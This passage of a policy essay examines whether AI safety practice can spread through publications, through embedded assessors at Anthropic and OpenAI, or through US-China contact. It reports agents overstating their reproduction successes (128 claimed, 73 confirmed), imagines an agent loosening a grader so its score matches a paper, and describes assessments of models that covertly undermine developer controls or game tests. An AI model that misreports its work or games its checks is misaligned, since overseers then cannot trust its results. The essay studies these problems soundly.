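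Nobody knows how many of the near misses were the agents' fault, because Salunkhe and colleagues did not ask people to reproduce the same papers on the same machines. Some targets may have been impossible for anyone to reproduce, since machine learning experiments vary from run to run and some published numbers may come from lucky runs. Recent models have nearly solved CORE-Bench, a test that uses only papers whose code is known to work. So much of the trouble in RECLAIM may come from releases that work only on their authors' machines, which is a problem for human readers too.

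The testers also left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, and ran each agent only once per paper. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, argue that a limit measured on one model is evidence only about that model on that date, since later models have tended to pass such limits within months. There is already some reason to expect this here, since RECLAIM's stronger agents skipped the checks less often than its weaker ones. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of Luna's training from a fairly vague prompt. Those stages include RLHF, which Zheng and colleagues had worked out by hand three years earlier. But GPT-5.6 Sol did this inside OpenAI, presumably with the company's own tools and code. An outsider with the same model and only a paper would have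 a harder job.

### A formal definition of missing know-how

Most of these tests measure how much agents recover but don't identify what kind of knowledge was missing. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses Collins's categories of relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge, and defines each by what an agent needs to recover it.

Rebuilding a method takes many decisions, such as how to prepare the data or how long to train. Li and colleagues imagine an agent that has four growing sets of resources:

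- R₀ is the paper.
- R₁ adds the papers it cites, with their code.
- R₂ adds what happens when the agent runs its own version, including error messages and results.
- R₃ adds the code and results of a wider group of papers that use similar methods.

A decision counts as tacit knowledge if the agent cannot settle it with R₀ but can with R₃. It is relational if R₁ is enough, somatic if it takes R₂, and collective if it takes R₃. For example, suppose a paper says it used "standard preprocessing". The steps are relational knowledge if a cited paper's code shows them, somatic if the agent has to try several versions and see the results to find the right one, and collective if it has to look at thirty papers to see what the field regards as standard.

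Their system, PaperRepro, has a mechanism for each kind of tacit knowledge. For relational knowledge, it ranks the cited papers by relevance and decides which components of the new method it can reuse, which it must adapt and which it must write from scratch. In two of the three fields they studied, more than 70% of the first draft came from other papers' code. For somatic knowledge, it runs the draft, checks for errors, compares its results with the published ones, edits the code and tries again. For collective knowledge, it rebuilds groups of similar papers in advance and records the tricks that recur and that help on other papers.

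Li and colleagues tested PaperRepro on 40 recent papers about recommendation systems, time series and graphs. They measured the gap between its results and those of the official code, as a percentage of the larger number. If the official code scores 0.80 and the rebuilt version 0.72, the gap is 10%. A version that does not run counts as a gap of 100%. PaperRepro's average gap was 10.0%, against 34.7% for the best rival system, which used the same language model. Experts who read the code also rated PaperRepro's code more faithful to the papers, at 8.5 out of 10 against 6.2.

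To see what each part contributed, they removed one at a time:

| Version of PaperRepro | Gap, recommendation | Gap, time series |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| Without sorting components from cited papers (relational) | 21.8% | 25.4% |
| Without running and correcting (somatic) | 49.6% | 52.3% |
| Without tricks from similar papers (collective) | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Without ranking cited papers by relevance | 44.3% | 47.7% |

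Running the code and correcting it helped most, but these results don't measure how much of each kind of knowledge papers leave out. Ranking papers by relevance, for example, corresponds to none of the three kinds of knowledge, yet removing it hurt performance almost as much as removing the running and correcting, because the later stages depend on it.

An agent that adjusts a training schedule after reading a log has no body to train, so "somatic" here does not have Collins's meaning. The agent's findings are closer to the short lead on the TEA laser, which anyone could write down once somebody had noticed it. Collins would probably call most of them relational, or unrecognised if the original authors did not know they mattered.

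The same goes for "collective". Collins thinks nobody could write such knowledge down, but PaperRepro stores it as notes in a file. Li and colleagues built one set of notes with a large model and another with a smaller one, and both sets also helped other models. They take this as confirmation that the knowledge is collective. One could equally say that anything a reader can use from a file is explicit by definition, and that they have shown how much of a field's custom people could write down if they tried.

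Their definition counts a decision as tacit only if an agent can recover it with R₃, so it excludes any knowledge that no amount of code and logs would reveal. The study therefore cannot show that such knowledge is absent from papers. The definition also depends on the agent, since a decision that one model cannot settle from the paper may be obvious to a better one. None of the four sets of resources includes contact with an author. It would have been useful to see which decisions an agent could settle only by asking one, since that would help show when contact is needed.

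### Matching a number and judging a risk

The argument for contact holds only if readers cannot recover missing know-how by trial and error at an acceptable cost. Agents have made trial and error much cheaper. Each attempt in RECLAIM cost about $12 on average, and each success cost about $66 including failed attempts. The people in PaperBench spent up to 48 hours on a single paper and still finished less than half the work. At the prices in RECLAIM, even a low success rate is useful because a developer can run an agent on the same paper twenty times, which is more attempts than any laser laboratory could have made.

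For that to work, the developer has to know which of the twenty attempts succeeded, and the agents' own reports are unreliable. In RECLAIM, the agents reported 128 successes, while the checks confirmed 73. MiniMax's agent reported 43 and the checks confirmed 10. DeepSeek's agent underreported, with 19 successes against 27 confirmed. The test of success is usually whether the result matches the published number, just as the test of the laser was whether it could vaporise concrete.

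Matching a published number is a less reliable sign of success than a laser burning concrete, because an agent can reach the right number in the wrong way. In the invented office test, the people rebuilding it got 40% instead of 12%. An agent told to close that gap might find the missing check on whether the AI agent being tested noticed the lost folder. Or it might tell the marking model to be more lenient until the figure reached 12%. Both versions would match the paper, but they would give different results on the next model, where the lenient version might pass an agent that lies.

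Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, ran into this problem when they trained an agent to rebuild figures from papers. They remark that a paper "lossily compresses the research" behind it, so detail is lost, and that matching a plot perfectly is not the same as replicating the work. Their agent, Faraday, never sees the original figure. A marking model scores how faithful the experiment was, whether the agent cheated, and how close its figure came to the original. To check the scores, they asked 20 people with research training to rank the attempts by their own judgment of what a faithful copy would look like.

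Faraday is a small model that gives instructions to GPT-5.5. On 60% of tasks from papers of a kind Faraday had not trained on, the grading model rated Faraday's work above that of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 working alone. Faraday was less likely to take shortcuts, and better at shrinking an experiment to fit an hour on part of one chip while preserving its purpose. So some of the skill of reading an incomplete paper can be trained into a model, and people who use that model do not need that skill themselves.

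Several features of safety work make it harder to rebuild than the papers in these tests. Many safety papers report results on a company's own closed-weight model, and RECLAIM excluded papers that depend on a paid or closed service. Some authors deliberately withhold their attack prompts, and an agent that finds its own attacks can't know whether they match the originals. A paper may give only one or two overall scores, which leaves an agent little to check its work against. Developers could fix this by publishing the verdict on each case, which the institutes shared with each other in their logs.

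A published number doesn't help researchers decide what to test, as OpenAI did when it judged that GPT-4's use of Base64 deserved an evaluation. It also doesn't help a red team that finds nothing, because the red team, unlike an agent rebuilding a paper, doesn't know whether there is an effect to find or how large it should be.

This may change as agents get better at research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that by September 2026 OpenAI had a system that could do several days' worth of a skilled researcher's work, on well-defined tasks and under human direction. Humans there still decide what the task should be. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of agents only a field and an instruction to make progress. The agents produced results in optimisation and physical science faster than the pair could review them, and the pair estimate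 that checking everything would take months. Agents could presumably produce candidate safety tests at the same rate. Somebody would then have to decide which tests measure a danger worth worrying about, and two developers who had read all the same papers could disagree.

It would be fairly easy to find out how much of a safety test agents can rebuild from a paper. A dozen teams that have published evaluations could each withhold one model's score. Agents would rebuild the tests from the papers and run them on those models, and the teams would compare the scores. Close agreement would mean that the agents had reproduced the test itself as well as its published result. Testing the agents' judgment would take longer. Researchers could ask the agents and the original team, separately, what they would examine first in a new model, then wait to see which failures its users ran into.

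## Safety frameworks on paper and reports from inside companies

An agent that rebuilds an evaluation can run it and get a score. A safety framework is supposed to determine how the developer responds to that score, and nobody can test a copy of a framework by running it. A second developer could write a near-identical document in a week, but whether that developer would make the same decisions depends on how much of the original company's decision-making is in the text.

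### What a framework contains

Companies give their safety frameworks different names, such as "preparedness framework" or "responsible scaling policy". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes what a complete framework would contain, borrowing from aviation, nuclear power and banking.

The company lists the risks it knows about, looks for others, and works out how each could cause harm. It then decides how much risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. Nobody can measure that risk directly, so the company picks one measurable sign of how dangerous the model is and another of how well the safeguards work, then sets how well the safeguards must work at a given level of danger. With invented numbers, the rule might be that if novices using the model complete half of a set of laboratory tasks, the filters must stop 99%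 of attempts to get that kind of help. If the filters fall short, the company pauses. The framework also names who makes these decisions and who checks them.

In practice, a decision looks more like the one in OpenAI's August 2026 update on its GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI judged that neither of two new models reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, so it kept the safeguards it already used for GPT-5.6. It tested capabilities at the models' highest reasoning effort to find the upper limit of what they could do. It tested safety at the lowest effort to capture the great majority of use. Another developer could copy both settings from the update, but would find it harder to reproduce how OpenAI judged from the results that the models did not reach "High".

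### Grading the documents

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria. They published a reason for each of the 780 marks and suggested improvements. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score if a company matched the best mark on every criterion |
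|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: thresholds and tests | 17% | 39% |

If a company adopted, on every point, the strongest commitment its peers had already published, it would score 54% overall, three times the median. All the documents are public, and a company can learn to copy a commitment to internal audits without visiting a peer. So missing tacit knowledge is a poor explanation for most of the shortfall. Some companies probably did not want to bind themselves. The shortfall is largest in governance, where companies can borrow ordinary practices from other industries.

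All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. The thresholds in their frameworks often relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. In the invented office test, two teams got 12% and 40% for the same model. If a framework promised closer monitoring of any agent that concealed "an unacceptable share" of its mistakes, neither team could tell from the text whether its result required that monitoring.

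For major steps such as pausing development, most companies wrote that they "may consider" the step or would take it "as appropriate". It is often unclear who makes the final decision or who can veto a release, so readers can't learn how staff settle disagreements. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in detail. Most also scored near zero on looking for unidentified risks, which is a large part of a red team's job.

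Some of these gaps may exist because companies lack the practices, not only because they left them out of their documents. If a company has never decided who can stop a release, a visitor cannot learn this from its staff. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that companies may do more or less than they write, and that the scores reflect whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. They also took their standard from industries with decades of practice, so low scores are unsurprising.

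### When the evidence is enough

Outside reviewers have had a partial view of how two companies move from test results to a decision. In one case, the nonprofit METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download. METR (2025) counted five of its six most urgent recommendations as implemented. It marked the sixth, which was to have clear criteria for classifying a model as High risk, as only partly addressed. OpenAI had not shared its thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure it followed to register them in advance, all of which Collins would call concealed knowledge. So even an invited reviewer did not get the information that a company copying the framework would probably need most.

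The other case concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because AI that builds better AI could advance faster than a company's safeguards. Anthropic's February 2026 report relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic and METR both had skilled staff and much of the same material, but disagreed about whether the evidence was enough.

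Anthropic and METR disagreed again over the next report. As Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic said in its public report in August that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read the private version, in which the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

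The public sentence was defensible, since Anthropic did think the factor was probably below two. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, while agreeing that the risk of catastrophe was low. Readers of the public version would have known that Anthropic thought the factor was below two, but not how close the judgment was.

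### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 the heads of both companies promised to admit embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a company with access close to that of an employee. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that a team from METR would start in October. The team's six members received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive findings, but it cannot veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

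OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes agreements the company signed in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their assignments differ a good deal.

| Assessor | Company | Arrangement | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Risks from Anthropic's models |
| METR | OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in one large training run; the monitors meant to catch misbehaviour |
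| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six staff for four months | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks on site | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and gaming of scores |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Researchers who study models' inner workings | Monitoring and debugging of training |

Outside assessors have less access than employees. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors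 can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

Von Arx wants interviews for a reason close to Collins's account of mismatched salience. "They help you find your blind spots," she said of employees. "They tell you what you're missing." The Glasgow physicists likewise saw Checkhov do things they would not have asked about. An assessor who must agree in advance on which records to see and whom to meet gets answers to questions already on the list. That may be enough for an audit, but it removes much of the advantage of visiting over exchanging emails.

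### What the assessors have reported

Apollo Research and Transluce have so far published plans but no findings, so they have not reported anything they learned only by working inside a company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four things to examine, including whether training rewards a model for undermining its developer's controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* was published on 13 November, and the six-week pilot had not ended by early December.

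In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and included about 15 interviews. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October, so most of it came before Anthropic announced the new access.

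METR learned several things that outsiders could not see. It learned when each model became available to most employees, which no outsider could know for unreleased models. A researcher said that some experiments used to go undone because each took a day or two to code, and that AI now let people try far more ideas. In informal polls, staff put the most capable internal model's effect on their own work at about 12 times on average, which METR treated as very loose evidence. METR also learned the private wording about the factor of two.

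These are facts about a company's speed and its judgment of its own evidence, not techniques for testing or red teaming that another developer could adopt. The report may contain less than METR learned, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Such a rule would remove know-how that is useful to competitors, though that know-how seems to concern building models more than making them safe. METR could say where the redactions mattered, and told readers they would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

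Access did not answer all of METR's questions either. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to combine it. Staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI. They were in a similar position to the laser developer who had four conflicting theories of how his device worked. A visitor cannot learn the answers to such questions from insiders, because the insiders do not have them.

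OpenAI's rules may keep similar details out of print. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which bar Apollo Research from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the assessors can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, the assessors can say so and explain how this limits their conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against publication of a careless remark. But a newcomer would want to hear an employee's offhand comment about how the team reads a borderline transcript in practice, and such comments are hard to confirm formally.

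The companies also chose their assessors and negotiated the terms. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), both had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, to protect trade secrets. Anthropic pays another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) notes that Anthropic itself said pooled or government money would be better. These conditions make a flattering report less convincing, but they matter less for METR's findings on the August report, which were unwelcome to the company that granted access.

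### Checking a company and learning from it

An outsider may enter a company to check whether it does what it says or to learn how to do the work, and only the second purpose concerns tacit knowledge. Suppose a company promises that two people read every suspicious transcript before a release. An inspector can confirm this from a log in an afternoon without getting better at reading transcripts. To learn that skill, the inspector would have to sit with the two readers, mark the same transcripts and find out where their marks differ.

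Most of the new arrangements are meant to check developers' safety claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that a developer state its safety claims and that assessors try to verify or falsify them, as auditors do in other industries. At OpenAI, Apollo Research will test, among other claims, the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also gives verifying safety commitments as a reason for having people inside the company, along with finding blind spots.

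The use of embedded assessors is therefore not evidence that papers fail to convey safety practice. Companies might need assessors even if their papers explained every method perfectly, because a clear explanation can still be false. Banks likewise have auditors even though their accounting rules are public.

The two purposes do overlap, because checking some claims takes expertise. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests go wrong, for example when a model behaves well only because it believes it is in training. Transluce can't judge how well OpenAI's tests catch deception without knowing a lot about designing such tests. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also argues that danger often comes as much from how a company handles its model, including its procedures, controls and norms, as from the model itself. How staff react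 when a monitor raises an alarm is harder to list than which uses the monitors cover, and is closer to what Collins means by collective tacit knowledge. Apollo Research was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the distinction between a model and how a company handles it is sound.

Goodfire's assignment comes closest to passing on a skill, in this case to OpenAI. Goodfire's researchers will use their own tools on OpenAI's models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's staff. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. This arrangement probably spreads know-how better than an audit does, because both sides work on the same problem and Goodfire has no reason to withhold what it knows from its client.

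METR could also become an indirect channel between the companies, since it works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Its staff will have to keep each company's secrets, but they can still use what they learn at one company to better judge which test results deserve suspicion at the other. Because they run evaluations themselves, they are better placed to pass on this kind of knowledge than the go-betweens in Collins's study who had never built a laser. No published evidence yet shows a practice moving between companies in this way.

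### Publishing more instead

Much of what METR learned at Anthropic was already in writing. The sentence about possibly exceeding a factor of two was in the private report, and Anthropic must have had a record of when each model reached its employees. Anthropic could have published both without giving outsiders access. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in 2025, it received three kinds of non-public evidence: existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. Only the interviews required a conversation. For the February 2026 report, METR drew on five passages missing from the public version and on answers to more than two dozen questions.

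So a developer that wants others to learn from its framework could publish a record of each release decision, with the test results, the objections, who decided and why. Readers could make their own decision from the results and then compare it with the company's, much as copiers of the office test could practise on 500 scored reports. After 20 such records, they would know fairly well how much doubt the company tolerates, which they couldn't learn from any definition of "High". Incident reports would show what the tests had missed, and test logs would let readers check the scores, as the government institutes did with each other's logs.

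Forms alone do not achieve this. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* includes a question about whether an organisation uses incident reports, including those that others share, to help identify risks. One organisation answered "yes". That may well be true, but another company cannot learn from it which reports to read or what to change afterwards.

Longer documents have done better. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report runs to 186 pages. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had been sceptical of such reports, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he says this one gives a lot of new and partly alarming information that the company did not have to disclose, and detailed insight into how its staff think. His praise assumes that Anthropic did not silently leave out the worst. Readers can't check this assumption from the document, which is a reason to have assessors even if disclosure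 improves.

Even the fullest archive would lack some information. The experiments that Anthropic's researchers used to skip appear in no log, because nobody ran them, and METR heard about them only by talking to someone. One good interview, perhaps by video, might be enough to record this kind of information. Other material exists in writing but is too sensitive to publish. Anthropic's examples are information that would help malicious actors and details of computing power and training. Someone can still review this material in confidence.

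Legal penalties may also make published documents less informative. Under California's SB-53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A lawyer reviewing a draft would have good reason to change "will pause" to "may consider pausing", and to keep a frank account of a disagreement out of the release record. Staff are likely to write more candidly in notes that only colleagues and an embedded assessor will read.

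## The record of contact between Western and Chinese developers

None of the outside assessors working inside Anthropic and OpenAI belongs to a Chinese organisation, so safety teams in Beijing or Shanghai have to learn about American practice mainly from what companies publish. Chinese organisations have used these publications to write safety frameworks, test models for dangerous abilities and, in Fudan's case, rebuild RLHF. This record should show how far publications can spread safety practice, although direct help from people also contributed to some of the documents.

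### Frameworks built on Western texts

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that trains its own models, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes it as a detailed process for monitoring and managing the risks of advanced models. A second version followed in July 2026. (The government's AI Safety Governance Framework is a different document, which officials drafted with research organisations and leading companies, as Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, reports.)

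The second version of the Chinese framework resembles OpenAI's. It has "red lines", which are outcomes that developers must not allow, and "yellow lines", which are early warnings that call for stronger safety measures. A model falls into a green, yellow or red zone. In the yellow zone the developer needs extra safeguards and authorisation, and in the red zone it may have to stop deployment or development. OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" ratings carry similar requirements. Both frameworks cover hacking and biological and chemical weapons, and the Chinese one also has red lines for large-scale persuasion and loss of control over AI.

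Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, adapted this scheme for open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. They work at Concordia AI and at Z.AI, the company that makes the GLM models. Many safeguards in ordinary frameworks assume that the developer can check who its customers are, filter their requests, or withdraw a faulty version. These measures don't work on copies that others have already downloaded. Tse and colleagues identified the steps that depend on the developer's control of the model and proposed replacements.

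For example, a company that keeps its model on its own servers can test it with the filters on, since that is how people will use it. Tse and colleagues want developers to test an open-weight model for what a well-resourced attacker could make it do after further training. An ability that is acceptable in a closed model can therefore be unacceptable in an open one. A team that had copied only the form of a Western policy would probably have missed this, so the document is decent evidence that readers can also learn the reasoning behind a framework.

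The document is less helpful on how to run the tests. Tse and colleagues point to work in which OpenAI's researchers trained an open-weight model for biological and cyber misuse, then compared it with other models to estimate how much danger a release would add. This tells readers that the experiment is worth doing, but gives them little guidance on how long to keep trying. A team that tries to make its model dangerous and fails is in the same position as a red team that finds nothing. On thresholds, Tse and colleagues ask for a "holistic judgment" of where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how much harm society can absorb. They attach no numbers to these factors, so two developers could follow the text faithfully and reach opposite decisions. Western frameworks have the same weakness.

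At least one release fits the framework. In August 2026 Z.AI, citing the risk of misuse, first let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings. It then widened access, and published the weights only after it finished its safety evaluations. The framework came out three months later, so it partly describes what Z.AI had already done. Two weeks before Z.AI's announcement, the American company Thinking Machines Lab had published *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which Tse and colleagues cite on staged release. Z.AI may have taken the idea of staged release from that publication, from academic papers dating back to 2023, or from its own security staff. Tse and colleagues do not report which test results would have stopped the release.

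### Help from people

The open-weight framework has more than 80 references, many to Western work, including reports by the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic. Judged by its references alone, the framework looks like a clear case of practice spreading through text.

In their acknowledgements, however, Tse and colleagues thank six people for comments, as well as the participants of two workshops, one in Paris and one in Shanghai, where the research organisation FAR.AI was co-host. One of the six, the Western researcher Stephen Casper, co-wrote at least six of the works they cite. These include a study of tampering attacks that supports one of the framework's main recommendations, that developers should always test what adversarial training can bring out of an open-weight model. Another, Kwan Yee Ng, helped to write the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*. Brian Tse had himself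 co-written a 2020 report, with dozens of mostly Western authors, on how developers can back up their safety claims.

The drafting team could therefore question people who had done the work the framework cites. Nobody has published what those people said or what changed in the draft. Comments on a draft usually correct a misreading or add a reference, and rarely teach anyone how to run a test. Even so, the framework cannot count as an example of what Chinese developers achieve from papers alone.

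Shanghai AI Laboratory's own testing is a somewhat better example. Its report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) lists the British institute's Inspect software among its references and credits Concordia AI with running the biological and chemical tests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), an update, adds 17 harder scenarios to PACEbench, a test of hacking ability, along with a method in which attacking and defending systems work against each other to patch weaknesses. The acknowledgements in both reports name Chinese colleagues and Concordia AI but no Western organisation. This is only weak evidence that no Westerner helped, since few people acknowledge informal conversations at conferences.

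The Shanghai laboratory may also have developed much of its skill in-house. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo, who attended the 2026 World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, argues that institutions that train large models acquire expertise that outside testers can't easily match, such as how safety training affects a model's other abilities and how test questions leak into training data. The laboratory also runs OpenCompass, a testing platform with hundreds of benchmarks. If Triolo is right, a developer can acquire a good part of the tacit knowledge behind evaluation by working on its own models, without visiting other developers.

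Publishing a test does not show that it works as intended. Singapore's institute found the fault in its mathematics score partly because two other teams had run the same test. No Western team has published a comparison of this kind with Shanghai's results, so a similar fault in a test of hacking or biology could go unnoticed.

### Officials and senior scientists

The two governments have discussed AI at the highest level, but the participants were rarely people who run tests. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side of the first dialogue, held in Geneva in May 2024, and several Chinese ministries took part, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

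In May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a new dialogue. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent indicated that it could begin within four to eight weeks, Concordia AI reported at the time. The first session took place in September during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents, and that chip export controls were not on the agenda. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the presidents then met in Washington without signing a formal AI agreement. They did agree to another round in November and to a communication channel, according to the Reuters report in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). As of 17 November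 the round had not taken place, and neither government had made clear who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The information the channel can carry depends on who staffs it. A duty officer can report that a model has attacked a hospital network, but explaining how testers might have caught the behaviour earlier takes someone who has read the transcripts. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, expects China's economic planning commission or the foreign ministry's arms control department to lead the Chinese delegation, and neither runs red teams. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) warns that leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless the agencies involved can evaluate models and define thresholds.

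Scientists have met more often, and less formally. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety, senior Western and Chinese academics agree on joint statements. WAIC brings many of the same people together every summer, and Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes it as a hub for workshops and side events. Speakers at Concordia AI's safety forum there in 2026 included the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory. Chinese and Western experts also contribute to the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio leads. Because the report summarises published research, its contributors have little occasion to watch each other test a model.

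These meetings have probably helped bring the two sides' vocabulary closer. Triolo heard a leading safety researcher joke that Xi's remarks on safety at WAIC "could have been written by me". Shared vocabulary is useful because teams have to agree on what an incident is before they can compare incidents, but papers already spread vocabulary better than any other part of a practice.

Several Chinese developers also signed the 2024 Seoul commitments, promising to publish safety frameworks, and 13 Chinese companies later signed commitments on AI agents, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Companies can sign such pledges without their testers meeting testers from other companies.

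### Researchers who worked together

Joint papers come much closer to the contact Collins saw in Glasgow. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers work together on AI more than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the Americans' most frequent foreign partner and kept that place in the rest of the paper's data. Most American safety papers still have no foreign co-author.

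Co-authors usually have to settle the details that a published method leaves vague, since they need one set of results. But the count of papers includes every kind of safety research, and proving a robustness result requires different skills from running a red-teaming campaign. The count also does not show whether co-authors shared an office for a year or exchanged drafts by email. Many co-authors were presumably students or academics with no part in a company's release decisions.

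Staff have also moved between the two sides. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. In 2015, a team at the laboratory led by Kaiming He introduced residual networks, which made it practical to train much deeper networks. American and Chinese research methods mixed there for years, which is good evidence that people can carry know-how across the Pacific when employers and governments let them. But this was know-how for building models, and most of it dated from before companies had red teams for chatbots.

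There is no comparable case in safety testing. China does not belong to the network of AI safety institutes, which had to decide what counts as a safe answer in Mandarin without a mainland Chinese institute.

Rivalry can stop such tests even between companies in the same country. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, but in 2026 they only "nearly agreed" to stress-test each other's public models, according to *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). A similar test between OpenAI and Alibaba would also face export rules and diplomatic suspicion.

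### What a conversation can give away

Bucknall and colleagues list four dangers when rivals work together on AI safety. The research may make AI more capable everywhere, or help a rival more than it helps one's own side. It may reveal national secrets, as when a test of cyberattacks on a power grid requires knowledge of the grid's weak points. And a partner may abuse its access, for example by hiding a back door in software the two sides build together.

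Bucknall and colleagues then go through four areas of work. Verification and protocols look easier to share. Verification means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. Examples of protocols are a common definition of an AI incident and standards for safety frameworks. Shared infrastructure and joint evaluations look harder, though Bucknall and colleagues do not advise against either, and they think general testing software such as Inspect is unlikely to reveal sensitive information. Two of them work at the Safe AI Forum, which helps to organise dialogues between Western and Chinese scientists, so they may be inclined to look for areas where cooperation can succeed.

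Their ranking of protocols as safer to discuss than evaluations is awkward for anyone who wants contact to spread know-how. Protocols are safe largely because they record what both sides already know, so neither side learns much technique from drafting them. Evaluations are risky because they depend on elicitation, the skill of getting the best performance out of a model, which also improves products. Evaluators found that telling a model to think step by step raised its scores, and some developers have since put that instruction into their models' system prompts. An American tester who explained to a Chinese colleague how to elicit a model's best hacking performance would be teaching a skill useful for both safety testing and cyberweapons.

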